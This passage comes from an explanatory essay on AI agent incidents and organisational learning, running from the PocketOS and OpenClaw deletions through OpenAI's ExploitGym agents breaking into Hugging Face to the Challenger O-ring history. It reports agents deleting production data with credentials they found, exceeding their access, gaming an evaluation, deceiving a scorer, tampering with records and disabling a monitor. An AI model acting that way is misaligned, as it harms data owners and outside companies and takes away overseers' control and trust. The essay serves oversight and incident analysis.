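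The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. If Yue is right about the cause, a longer trial might not have helped, because a small inbox would never have filled the available space. She had also removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive.

It isn't clear whether Yue got the emails back, or whether OpenClaw's developers changed anything because of her case. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent promised it wouldn't happen again. But such a promise is at most one more instruction, and the agent apparently deleted the emails because it had lost an earlier one. A month later, OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agents Cause Data Loss and Operational Disruption Due to Malfunctions* (2026) recorded more unauthorised deletions by OpenClaw agents.

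### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, the company lost its production database, the one its customers depended on. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane says he was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and, without asking, tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

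It needed an access token to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the production data, and the backups stored with it were lost too.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Because the harm spread to outsiders, this counts as a severe failure under the earlier definition, though a small one. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April.

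Railway also changed its software. According to the company's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

The two men disagree about the token. Crane writes that all of Railway's tokens had complete authority, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but admits that the website didn't make this option obvious. They are partly talking about different limits, since Abdelwahab's restrict where a token works, while Crane also wanted to restrict what it can do, so that a token for managing domains could never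 delete a volume. On Railway's forum, sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* what the company would change. One reply confirmed the two-day delay, and another user still wanted tokens with a narrower scope.

Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the agent's reasons, because it wrote the confession afterwards and in answer to an accusation. But a bad guess fits the sequence of events better than a wish to harm the company.

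### The same defect at other companies

Replit's repairs did not protect anyone who used a different product. In late February 2026, within days of Yue's post, the operator of the course platform DataTalks.Club was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to change the platform's infrastructure. The agent wiped the production system, including two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic snapshots. In a first-person account in the AI Incident Database, the operator admits relying on the agent too much. Amazon's support staff helped restore the database in about a day. Two months later, PocketOS lost both its data and its backups in much the same way.

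The cause was therefore the same in each case. An agent could destroy live data, with little to stop it except its instructions and its own judgement. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website, but it had not applied this precaution everywhere. Its chief executive told Crane that the deletion "shouldn't be possible" and that the company had tests for it.

Lessons from these failures may not spread well partly because companies publish so little about the causes. The security company Manifold Security compiled 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan,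 2025) had already warned that public reports leave out useful material such as the agent's written reasoning and browsing history.

Responsibility is also spread across several companies. PocketOS used an Anthropic model inside a Cursor tool on servers run by Railway, and each of those three suppliers could have made the deletion less likely. Railway has made a fix, but it protects only Railway's customers.

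### Repairs to the model and repairs around it

A developer can try to make the model less likely to delete things, or someone can change what happens when it tries. One of these fixes would limit a severe failure much more than the other.

| Repair | What it would have done in these cases | What it would do about a severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| Training or instructing the model to ask first | Made deletions less likely, but Lemkin, Yue and Crane had all given relevant instructions | Help only if the model applies the lesson in a new situation |
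| Narrower permissions | Stopped the PocketOS deletion, if the token had covered only domains | Limit most kinds of harm, whatever the agent's reason for acting |
| Delayed deletion and separate backups | Let the owner undo the damage quickly | Limit destruction, but not theft, leaks or payments |
| Confirmation by a person, enforced by software | Stopped each deletion, if the person read the request | Help only while people still check what they approve |

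The last row depends on people's habits, which the section on Challenger discusses. It also requires the software to store the approval where the agent can't lose it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), which examines nine agent incidents, proposes recording consent as data in the software around the agent instead of as a sentence in the conversation. Context compaction could not have erased Yue's instruction from such a record, and each unapproved deletion would have been identified as a violation. But this works only when the agent deletes through a tool that specifies what it is deleting. If the agent types a general command into a terminal, the record can show that someone approved the command but not which files it would remove.

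In the earlier model, delaying deletion by 48 hours has the unusual advantage of lowering q, the chance of a severe failure, without changing p, the chance of a visible everyday one. Training the agent to delete less, by contrast, lowers p and may leave q unchanged. With the delay, the agent still deletes the volume and the owner still sees that it has gone, but the owner can restore it, so what would have been a disaster becomes a near miss. The number of warnings per severe failure therefore rises. But undoing the deletion may become so easy that nobody bothers to report it, which would lower r, the chance that someone notices a relevant failure and acts on it.

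None of Railway's changes addresses the most worrying part of the PocketOS case, which is that an agent met an obstacle, searched for a credential nobody had given it for that purpose, and used it. That behaviour could just as well lead to a leak of customer records, which a delay on deletions would not undo. Narrower tokens would help, unless the agent found another token with broader permissions.

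### What incident collections count

The collections of incidents can't show whether failures like these are becoming rarer, and their totals differ widely. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, including unauthorised deletions, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. Many of these are security flaws that researchers reported before anyone suffered harm, and only 92 are failures that no attacker set off. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* relays a claim by unnamed sources that AI companies and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of episodes, many of them undisclosed.

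Another collection, the Orca AI Incident Archive, had 121 entries for all of 2025 and 232 for roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026). That is about two and a half times as many per month. This increase doesn't show that agents were becoming less reliable, because the archive includes research and policy news, and only 127 of its 354 entries involve confirmed harm.

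Even in a list of pure accidents, the number of reports would be a poor guide to the failure rate, because it also depends on how many tasks agents carry out and what share of failures reach the press. Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks in one year and wrongly delete something in one task in 10,000, and the press covers 1% of those deletions. That makes ten reports. The next year, agents carry out 50 million tasks and the press covers 2% of deletions. Even if the failure rate halves, the number of reports rises to 50. Reports can also fall while agents get worse, if the press loses interest.

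Press attention also affects which cases people hear about. A safety director at Meta who loses her email is more newsworthy than an accountant who does. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn that their registry can't provide failure rates or trends, and note that NASA gives a similar warning about its voluntary aviation reporting system. The developers' own measurements, which an earlier section covers for Claude, at least have a known number of trials.

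The entries can also be wrong about the damage. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly machine-written record, lists permanent data loss, although Replit recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry describes only an attempt to delete emails, while the press reported that they were deleted.

Perez's finding, mentioned earlier, that nothing stopped the system in roughly 80% of incidents also comes from the AI Incident Database. It does not necessarily mean that people failed to learn from those incidents, because his rules do not count an apology, a later patch or a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so it would presumably count as unstopped however good Railway's repairs were.

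The coding of incidents is also only moderately reliable. The two language models that did it, which came from rival companies, agreed in 80% of incidents on what, if anything, had stopped the system, but they would have agreed in over 60% by chance because "no stop" is a common answer. Perez resolved the disagreements using rules he had set in advance. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. Only 120 of the incidents involved agents as he defines them, including self-driving cars and patrol robots, and 81 of those incidents concerned physical harm. Something stopped the system in 32% of the 120, compared with 18% of incidents with non-agentic tools. Much of this evidence concerns vehicles and robots, however, so it is weak evidence about coding agents.

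### Rocket launches and the size of a failure

Spaceflight offers better data on whether organizations learn from failure, because failed launches are hard to hide. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, examined how past successes and past failures each affected the performance of organizations around the world that launch satellites, rockets and shuttles into orbit.

Madsen and Desai found that organizations learned more effectively from failures than from successes and retained those lessons longer. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that organizations that fail spectacularly often do better in the long run, which suggests that large failures taught more than small ones. If so, people learn least from the failures that do the least harm. In *Learning From Failed Attempts*,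 Morgan reports that Madsen advises companies to draw lessons from smaller and cheaper mistakes. That advice is sensible, but Madsen's own results suggest that organizations don't readily follow it.

There is serious doubt about research of this kind. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) simulated data in which nobody learned anything, and one of the standard methods still found strong learning from failure. Suppose a company makes ten launches and two of them fail at random. After the second failure, all its remaining launches succeed, simply because there were only two failures. A method that compares each launch with the company's own average can mistake this for learning. With improved methods, Bennett and Snyder found no direct evidence of learning from failure in data on liver transplants. Their paper cites the launch study, but that doesn't establish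 that the study has the same flaw. The launch result remains plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests.

### Pressure more than knowledge

A launch company that loses a rocket usually builds the next one itself, so it can apply what it learned. Lessons from agent failures have to reach other companies too, and so far they mostly haven't. Replit and Railway each made repairs soon after a customer complained in public, but people elsewhere kept losing data for much the same reason. In terms of the earlier model, r was high at the company in the news and low everywhere else.

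The companies also learned little that was new from those failures. Engineers have long known that they should keep backups away from the original and give a program no more access than it needs. Railway already delayed deletions on its website, and Replit already offered rollback. The incidents put pressure on companies to extend these precautions to agents. If such deletions become rare, that pressure will weaken, but a company that takes the precautions anyway will lose very little by having fewer incidents to learn from.

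Yue's case is different, because few people would have predicted that a full inbox could make an agent lose its instruction to wait. Weeks of testing had not revealed the problem, which came to light through a real failure. Developers have the most to lose if failures like this one are no longer seen, yet as of its last review of the case in June 2026, AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* listed no published investigation.

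## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face: which earlier signs were seen

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People who lose a database to an agent tend to find out quickly, but OpenAI took nine days to discover the break-in. By then, some of its staff had been seeing related behaviour for nearly two months. The incident is therefore a useful case for studying what happens to warnings inside a company that builds and monitors agents.

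Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one, a technical report on the attack and the months before it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work at METR and Redwood Research, which study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and they spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. The agreed scope of their investigation left out the earlier incidents in training, the origins of the behaviour and OpenAI's response, so nearly all the evidence on earlier signs comes from OpenAI itself.

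### An evaluation with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each exercise gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are unintentionally impossible, because the flaw is not serious enough to expose the data.

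OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents starting on 7 July. Many of the agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another on a shared service meant for delivering software. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

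Within four hours, the agents had a way to work out the correct answer to any exercise, which they could have submitted for full marks. But they wrongly believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they spent the next few days trying to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to the exercises. In both accounts, the agents wanted a passing score.

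About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They ran code on Hugging Face's live systems, copied four private code repositories and read some private data. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that this was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they expected it to help with the cheating and were inclined to help other agents. The attack was a severe failure under the earlier definition because it harmed an outside company.

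### Nine days to find the source

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. On 16 July, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose it was, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking the company's own research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them after the attack on its systems. OpenAI announced the next day that its agents were connected to that attack.

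OpenAI was lucky that the agents had kept going, because the alarm had nothing to do with Hugging Face, and without it OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might eventually have traced the attack, but OpenAI would then have been relying on the victim to discover what its agents had done.

### What OpenAI had already seen

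Before July, OpenAI had also seen problems with the model built for long tasks, described in an earlier section, and had restricted access to it. The signs in the table below are more closely connected with the attack because they involved the same shared service.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | When OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One tried and failed to reach the internet during training, because its task was accidentally impossible | Apparently in the later investigation | Nothing at the time |
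| 12 to 26 May | Several left notes for one another in training, and some gained internet access | An internal team saw some of this around 26 May | Reports no action before July |
| 26 and 27 June | They took control of the shared service and scanned the internal network | It noticed the scanning on 27 June and the takeover on 5 July | Let the test continue |
| 4 July | Their heavy traffic put the service out of action | 5 July | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |

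The alert on 27 June was the best opportunity to prevent the attack. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop, and the breach began two weeks later.

A lawsuit by the state of California alleges that OpenAI took the scanning for part of the hacking test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). That would be an easy mistake to make, because an alarm that detects hacking goes off whenever a company tells its agents to hack something, and staff may get used to it. The alarm is useful only if somebody checks whether the agents are attacking the practice target or the systems around it.

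The outage a week later gave OpenAI a second chance. This time the responders found that agents had gained full control of the service. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and told the software's developer. But the people in charge of incident response didn't realize how important the message board was, although another team had seen agents using it in May. Somebody at OpenAI noticed signs more than once, but the information didn't reach the people who could have acted on it, or they judged it less serious than it was. The chance of a useful response (r in the earlier model) was therefore low.

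New agents reached the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. OpenAI had blocked the routes that earlier agents used, but these agents found another. Some of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board was in use. Blocking the earlier routes did not change what the model had learned. Similarly, a developer might stop an agent from misdirecting catalogues without changing how it picks recipients.

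Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having both missed signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have led it to respond earlier.

### Whether the signs shared a cause with the attack

The evidence for a shared cause is much stronger here than in the shutdown experiments, because OpenAI could examine how it had trained the model. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for successful attempts and becomes more likely to repeat whatever produced them. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website did not allow. The agent took control of the underlying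 computer to change the time, and was also rewarded.

OpenAI found that its agents cheated more over the training runs that contributed to the attack. They also increasingly probed the surrounding computer systems, especially when the tools they expected were missing or broken. But most of the cheating was mild, such as finding an answer on a public website, and OpenAI points out that users sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut.

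Hardly any of this would have appeared in a count of everyday failures. An agent that copies the answer gets full marks, so its developer counts it as a success. A model that learns to cheat can therefore seem to make fewer mistakes while it becomes more likely to cause a severe failure, even if it doesn't try to hide its cheating from people.

Counting violations without separating them by severity wouldn't have been enough either. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply.

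Impossible tasks were another common factor. The agents that tried to reach the internet in May could not finish their tasks because files they needed were missing. In ExploitGym, OpenAI found 198 exercises that no model had ever solved. These were 22% of the exercises but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

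The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing the wrong goal, a passing score, and did not simply misunderstand their task. Their instructions said to use the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. The agents understood this well enough to spend days planning how to disguise a violation. The possible cause raised in an earlier section, that nobody had told them whether the task or its limits came first, is therefore only part of the explanation.

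Clearer instructions still seem to matter a lot. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside an exercise. That fits Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini stopped resisting shutdown when researchers told it what took priority. OpenAI's experiments don't show that the better-instructed agents had lost the tendency to pursue a passing score by any means, and a hundredfold reduction could still leave many violations among tens of thousands of agents.

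It is less clear whether the problems with the model for long tasks had the same cause. Persistence could explain both, but OpenAI's technical report does not connect them.

### The pauses and what happened after them

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July. For two weeks, it also paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

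Its plan for preventing another attack included stricter isolation, changes to training and automated monitors that read the agents' reasoning. If a monitor raises a severe alert and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than extra alerts would, because the staff on call that day already knew what the agents were doing.

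OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but it is easier to catch an incident that has already happened than one nobody has seen before.

On 20 September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the company's second halt in three months and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

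OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days, which means it began on the day of the escape. California says it lasted five days, apparently counting from about when OpenAI announced it.

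During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. They found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape isolation, reach the internet and communicate between tasks. OpenAI says it fixed these and found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangements as an "offline world". The August repairs had left serious gaps, but the exercise let OpenAI find some of them before they harmed another company.

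Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two newly disclosed incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, reports that agents also turned off one of the company's safeguards. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing and disclosed only 27 of those cases. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations, and that OpenAI says every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem.

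### What the recurrence says about iterative correction

The incidents on US government websites that OpenAI disclosed in September dated from the summer, and OpenAI found many others by going back over old records. A new disclosure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the repairs have failed again. A better search raises the total even if agents have stopped misbehaving. Judging the repairs requires knowing when each incident happened and how much work the agents were doing at the time.

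The escape of 20 September happened after the repairs, so they were incomplete. It came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run. Even if it was the only escape in that period, one event is very little evidence of the underlying rate. If escapes happen independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one every four days, which would be alarming, to about one every two and a half years, which might be a great improvement.

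There is better evidence that OpenAI had become quicker to respond. In June, it let agents continue after learning that they were using a shared service to move around its network. In September, it says, it contained a much smaller breach and stopped training on other models as well. Iterative correction should work this way, with r rising after a severe failure. But OpenAI became quicker to respond only after an attack on another company, even though there had been at least three smaller signs before it.

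The recurrence also shows how hard it was for OpenAI to fix both the containment around its models and the training that made them look for gaps in it. A research model's escape through a faulty setting shows that the containment had a gap and that the model was still inclined to use one. It doesn't show whether that inclination had weakened. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare models from before and after the training changes on the same impossible tasks, in an environment with deliberate gaps.

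### Cotra's argument that this may be the clearest warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, expects later incidents to be harder to recognise. In *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, she says this incident might be the clearest warning shot "we ever get" for loss of control. The agents were capable enough to carry out a long, difficult project, but seemed completely uninterested in hiding it from people. They attacked an outside company that wasn't very important to their plans, and which made the attack public. They also left records that investigators could read, including their reasoning in English.

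Any of these could change. Cotra thinks future agents will probably pay more attention to people, for instance because companies include more human judgement in training. They might then secretly take over some of a developer's computers, with no victim outside the company to raise the alarm. They might also tamper with the records, or reason in a form that people can't read. She thinks much worse things will probably happen, but they may never be as clear as this incident "before it's far too late".

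Her argument resembles Carlsmith's, but she has some evidence that he lacked in 2021. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators studied showed a clear interest in altering those records. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. These were obvious small tests, and more extensive tampering would have been harder to find. The agents had some of the skills needed for concealment, but they were using them to fool the automated scorer, and neither investigation found much sign that they were trying to fool people.

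The agents wrongly thought an automated scorer was reading their transcripts, and this belief gave them a reason to hide the cheating instead of deterring them. An agent that expected people to read its transcripts might do the same, or it might behave well, since a person who can ask questions and check other evidence is harder to fool than a program. The July records don't show which is more likely, because the agents hardly thought about people at all.

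### Withdrawing a model and trying again

Cotra also worries about how developers respond to incidents. If a model misbehaves, the company may withdraw it and train another by a slightly different method, which might hide the problem without fixing it.

For example, suppose a training method produces a sound model 60% of the time, a model that visibly misbehaves 30% of the time, and a model with a hidden problem 10% of the time. The developer withdraws every visibly bad model and tries again until one passes. The final model then has a hidden problem in 10 out of 70 cases, or about 14%. This is much lower than the original 40% chance of some problem, but any problem that remains is hidden.

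Now suppose the developer uses the first failure to find and fix what was wrong with the training, and this makes both kinds of bad model half as common. Of every 100 models, 80 are sound, 15 misbehave visibly and five have a hidden problem. Once the visibly bad models are withdrawn, 85 remain, and five of those, or about 6%, have a hidden problem. That is less than half the risk that would remain if the developer only withdrew the visibly bad models and didn't fix the training.

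Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could have either effect, depending on what OpenAI changes before the next release. Some of its plans address the cause, such as catching misbehaviour in training before it becomes established. Others penalise misbehaviour that a reward model detects. Cotra prefers to remove the training tasks that encourage cheating. She warns that if a developer discards only the attempts in which a monitor catches cheating, training still rewards undetected cheating, so the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

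She also regrets that OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the attack. Locking it away makes another attack by that model less likely, but prevents researchers from testing what would have changed its behaviour. With secure access, they could have varied the instructions or given the model solvable tasks, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did with Gemini.

### Many warnings, and who finds them

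The Hugging Face attack was one of many warnings in 2026, so warnings do not seem to have become scarce. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations, and The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. If California's figure of 80 is right, OpenAI alone averaged more than one relevant incident a week, even if they were spread over a whole year.

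Cotra's claim is about how clear the warnings are, so a large number of them doesn't refute it. But many of the other incidents were discovered without anything as conspicuous as the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce, an outside evaluator, reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack a US Department of Education website, though Condon notes that OpenAI had not confirmed this. The department said it found no evidence of any impact, so if Transluce was right, investigators found an attempt that had no apparent effect on its target.

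METR and Redwood had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times. Looking for weaknesses in this way is better than waiting for agents to attack an organization that then makes the attack public.

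METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. The aim is to learn what motives led to the misbehaviour and how training produced those motives. The investigation of the July attack covered the agents' reasoning but had to leave out how training produced the behaviour. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

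Better investigation can make up for a lack of obvious victims, but only if the records are truthful and someone can read them. Even in July, Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, and their second and third visits to OpenAI substantially changed their understanding. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

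## Challenger's O-rings and agent permission prompts: how harmless anomalies come to be accepted

Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw agents scanning the company's internal network and let the test continue. People can notice a small failure, even study it closely, and still decide it is safe to carry on. The best-documented example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The accident was caused by a failed seal, and engineers had been finding damage to the same kind of seal for more than four years.

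The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organization comes to accept an anomaly because it has repeatedly done no harm. According to *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the 'Normalization of Deviance'* (Hond, 2025), her 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision made the idea widely known.

### Seals that were never meant to burn

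Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between the cases, and putty was meant to keep the burning gas away from them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

A 1977 test gave a warning before the first flight. The joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Engineers at the NASA centre that managed the boosters objected to the design in writing, and mentioned "catastrophic failure" in one memo. NASA tried thicker shims and larger rings but kept the basic design.

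After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. When a flight in February 1984 came back with two damaged rings, Thiokol argued for continuing to fly. It calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had still held at 3,000 pounds per square inch in the laboratory. NASA concluded that the damage did not justify delaying launches.

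This argument had some merit, since it offered a mechanism, a predicted maximum and a test. But the margin was only about 5%, and the calculation assumed that the ring had sealed before the gas reached it. The argument also set an acceptable amount of erosion, although the rings were never supposed to erode at all.

| Flight | What inspectors found | Why flights continued |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A primary ring eroded by 0.053 inches | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty, and nobody raised the damage at the top-level review before the next flight |
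| February 1984 | Two eroded primary rings | The predicted maximum was less than the damage a ring had survived in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | Hot gas past primary rings, and heat damage to a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring that eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and an eroded backup | Staff blamed a leak test that was too weak to reveal an unsealed ring |

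According to the Commission's record of each flight, at least one O-ring had damage or signs of heat on 14 of the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last. This happened on two of the first nine flights and 12 of the next 15, so the small failures were frequent and becoming more so.

NASA's own checks were partly responsible for the damage. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the rings to check that they sealed, and the air blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas later reached the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew the test could do this but wanted to be certain that each joint passed.

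The flight of April 1985 gave the clearest warning, because the erosion in a nozzle joint was almost twice the predicted maximum. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, later suggested that the failed prediction should also have cast doubt on the analysis of the joints between the cases. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed a launch constraint, which required NASA to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. He then waived the constraint for all seven remaining flights, including Challenger's last.

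### The flights that managers left out

On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold could stop the O-rings from sealing. The managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damage and saw no pattern, since damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F. When the undamaged flights are included, the joints between the cases had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The rings were at about 31°F for Challenger's launch, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

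That comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of cold, because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure in these joints to its highest level. Among the 15 flights at that pressure, the joints suffered damage on all four cold flights and two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the six with damage would have been about 1 in 90. This is still strong evidence, though slightly weaker if the line between cold and warm was chosen after seeing the data.

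The safe returns were much weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed. If every flight with a damaged ring had the same independent chance of disaster, fourteen safe returns would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as 19% per flight.

### Vaughan's explanation and the Commission's

Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers did not knowingly gamble, because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'".

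In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes three ways the evidence misled engineers. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage often came before one with less or none, and engineers thought they had fixed the problem. For example, two clean flights followed the damage of August 1984. Other signals were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. The damage of January 1985 seems to fit here, since Thiokol associated it with the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Still other signals became routine, and people took the repeating pattern to mean that the machine was working as predicted. Every mission also had anomalies in many parts of the shuttle, so burned O-rings didn't stand out.

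Senior officials relied on the booster project for their information, and each review built on the previous one's conclusion that the damage was acceptable. The Commission put more of the blame on managers, saying they had minimized the problem in briefings and reports. Both accounts have support, but Vaughan's better explains why replacing the managers did not prevent the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after NASA had come to accept foam breaking off the fuel tank and striking the orbiter.

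Some Thiokol engineers had not accepted the damage. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president that a failed joint between the cases could kill people. In October, his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report with the word "HELP!", and by December Ebeling was telling colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. That month, NASA asked Thiokol to clear old problems off its tracking list, and Thiokol proposed closing the seal problem. NASA's system marked it as closed five days before the launch, which Mulloy later said was an error.

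In the earlier model's terms, p was high because visible failures were common, and c was high because they shared a cause with the disaster. But r was low, because people noticed and studied the failures but hardly anyone with the authority to stop flights acted on them. Managers at Texas City mostly ignored the signals that mattered, whereas people at NASA spent years analysing them and reached the wrong conclusion.

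### Experiments on near misses

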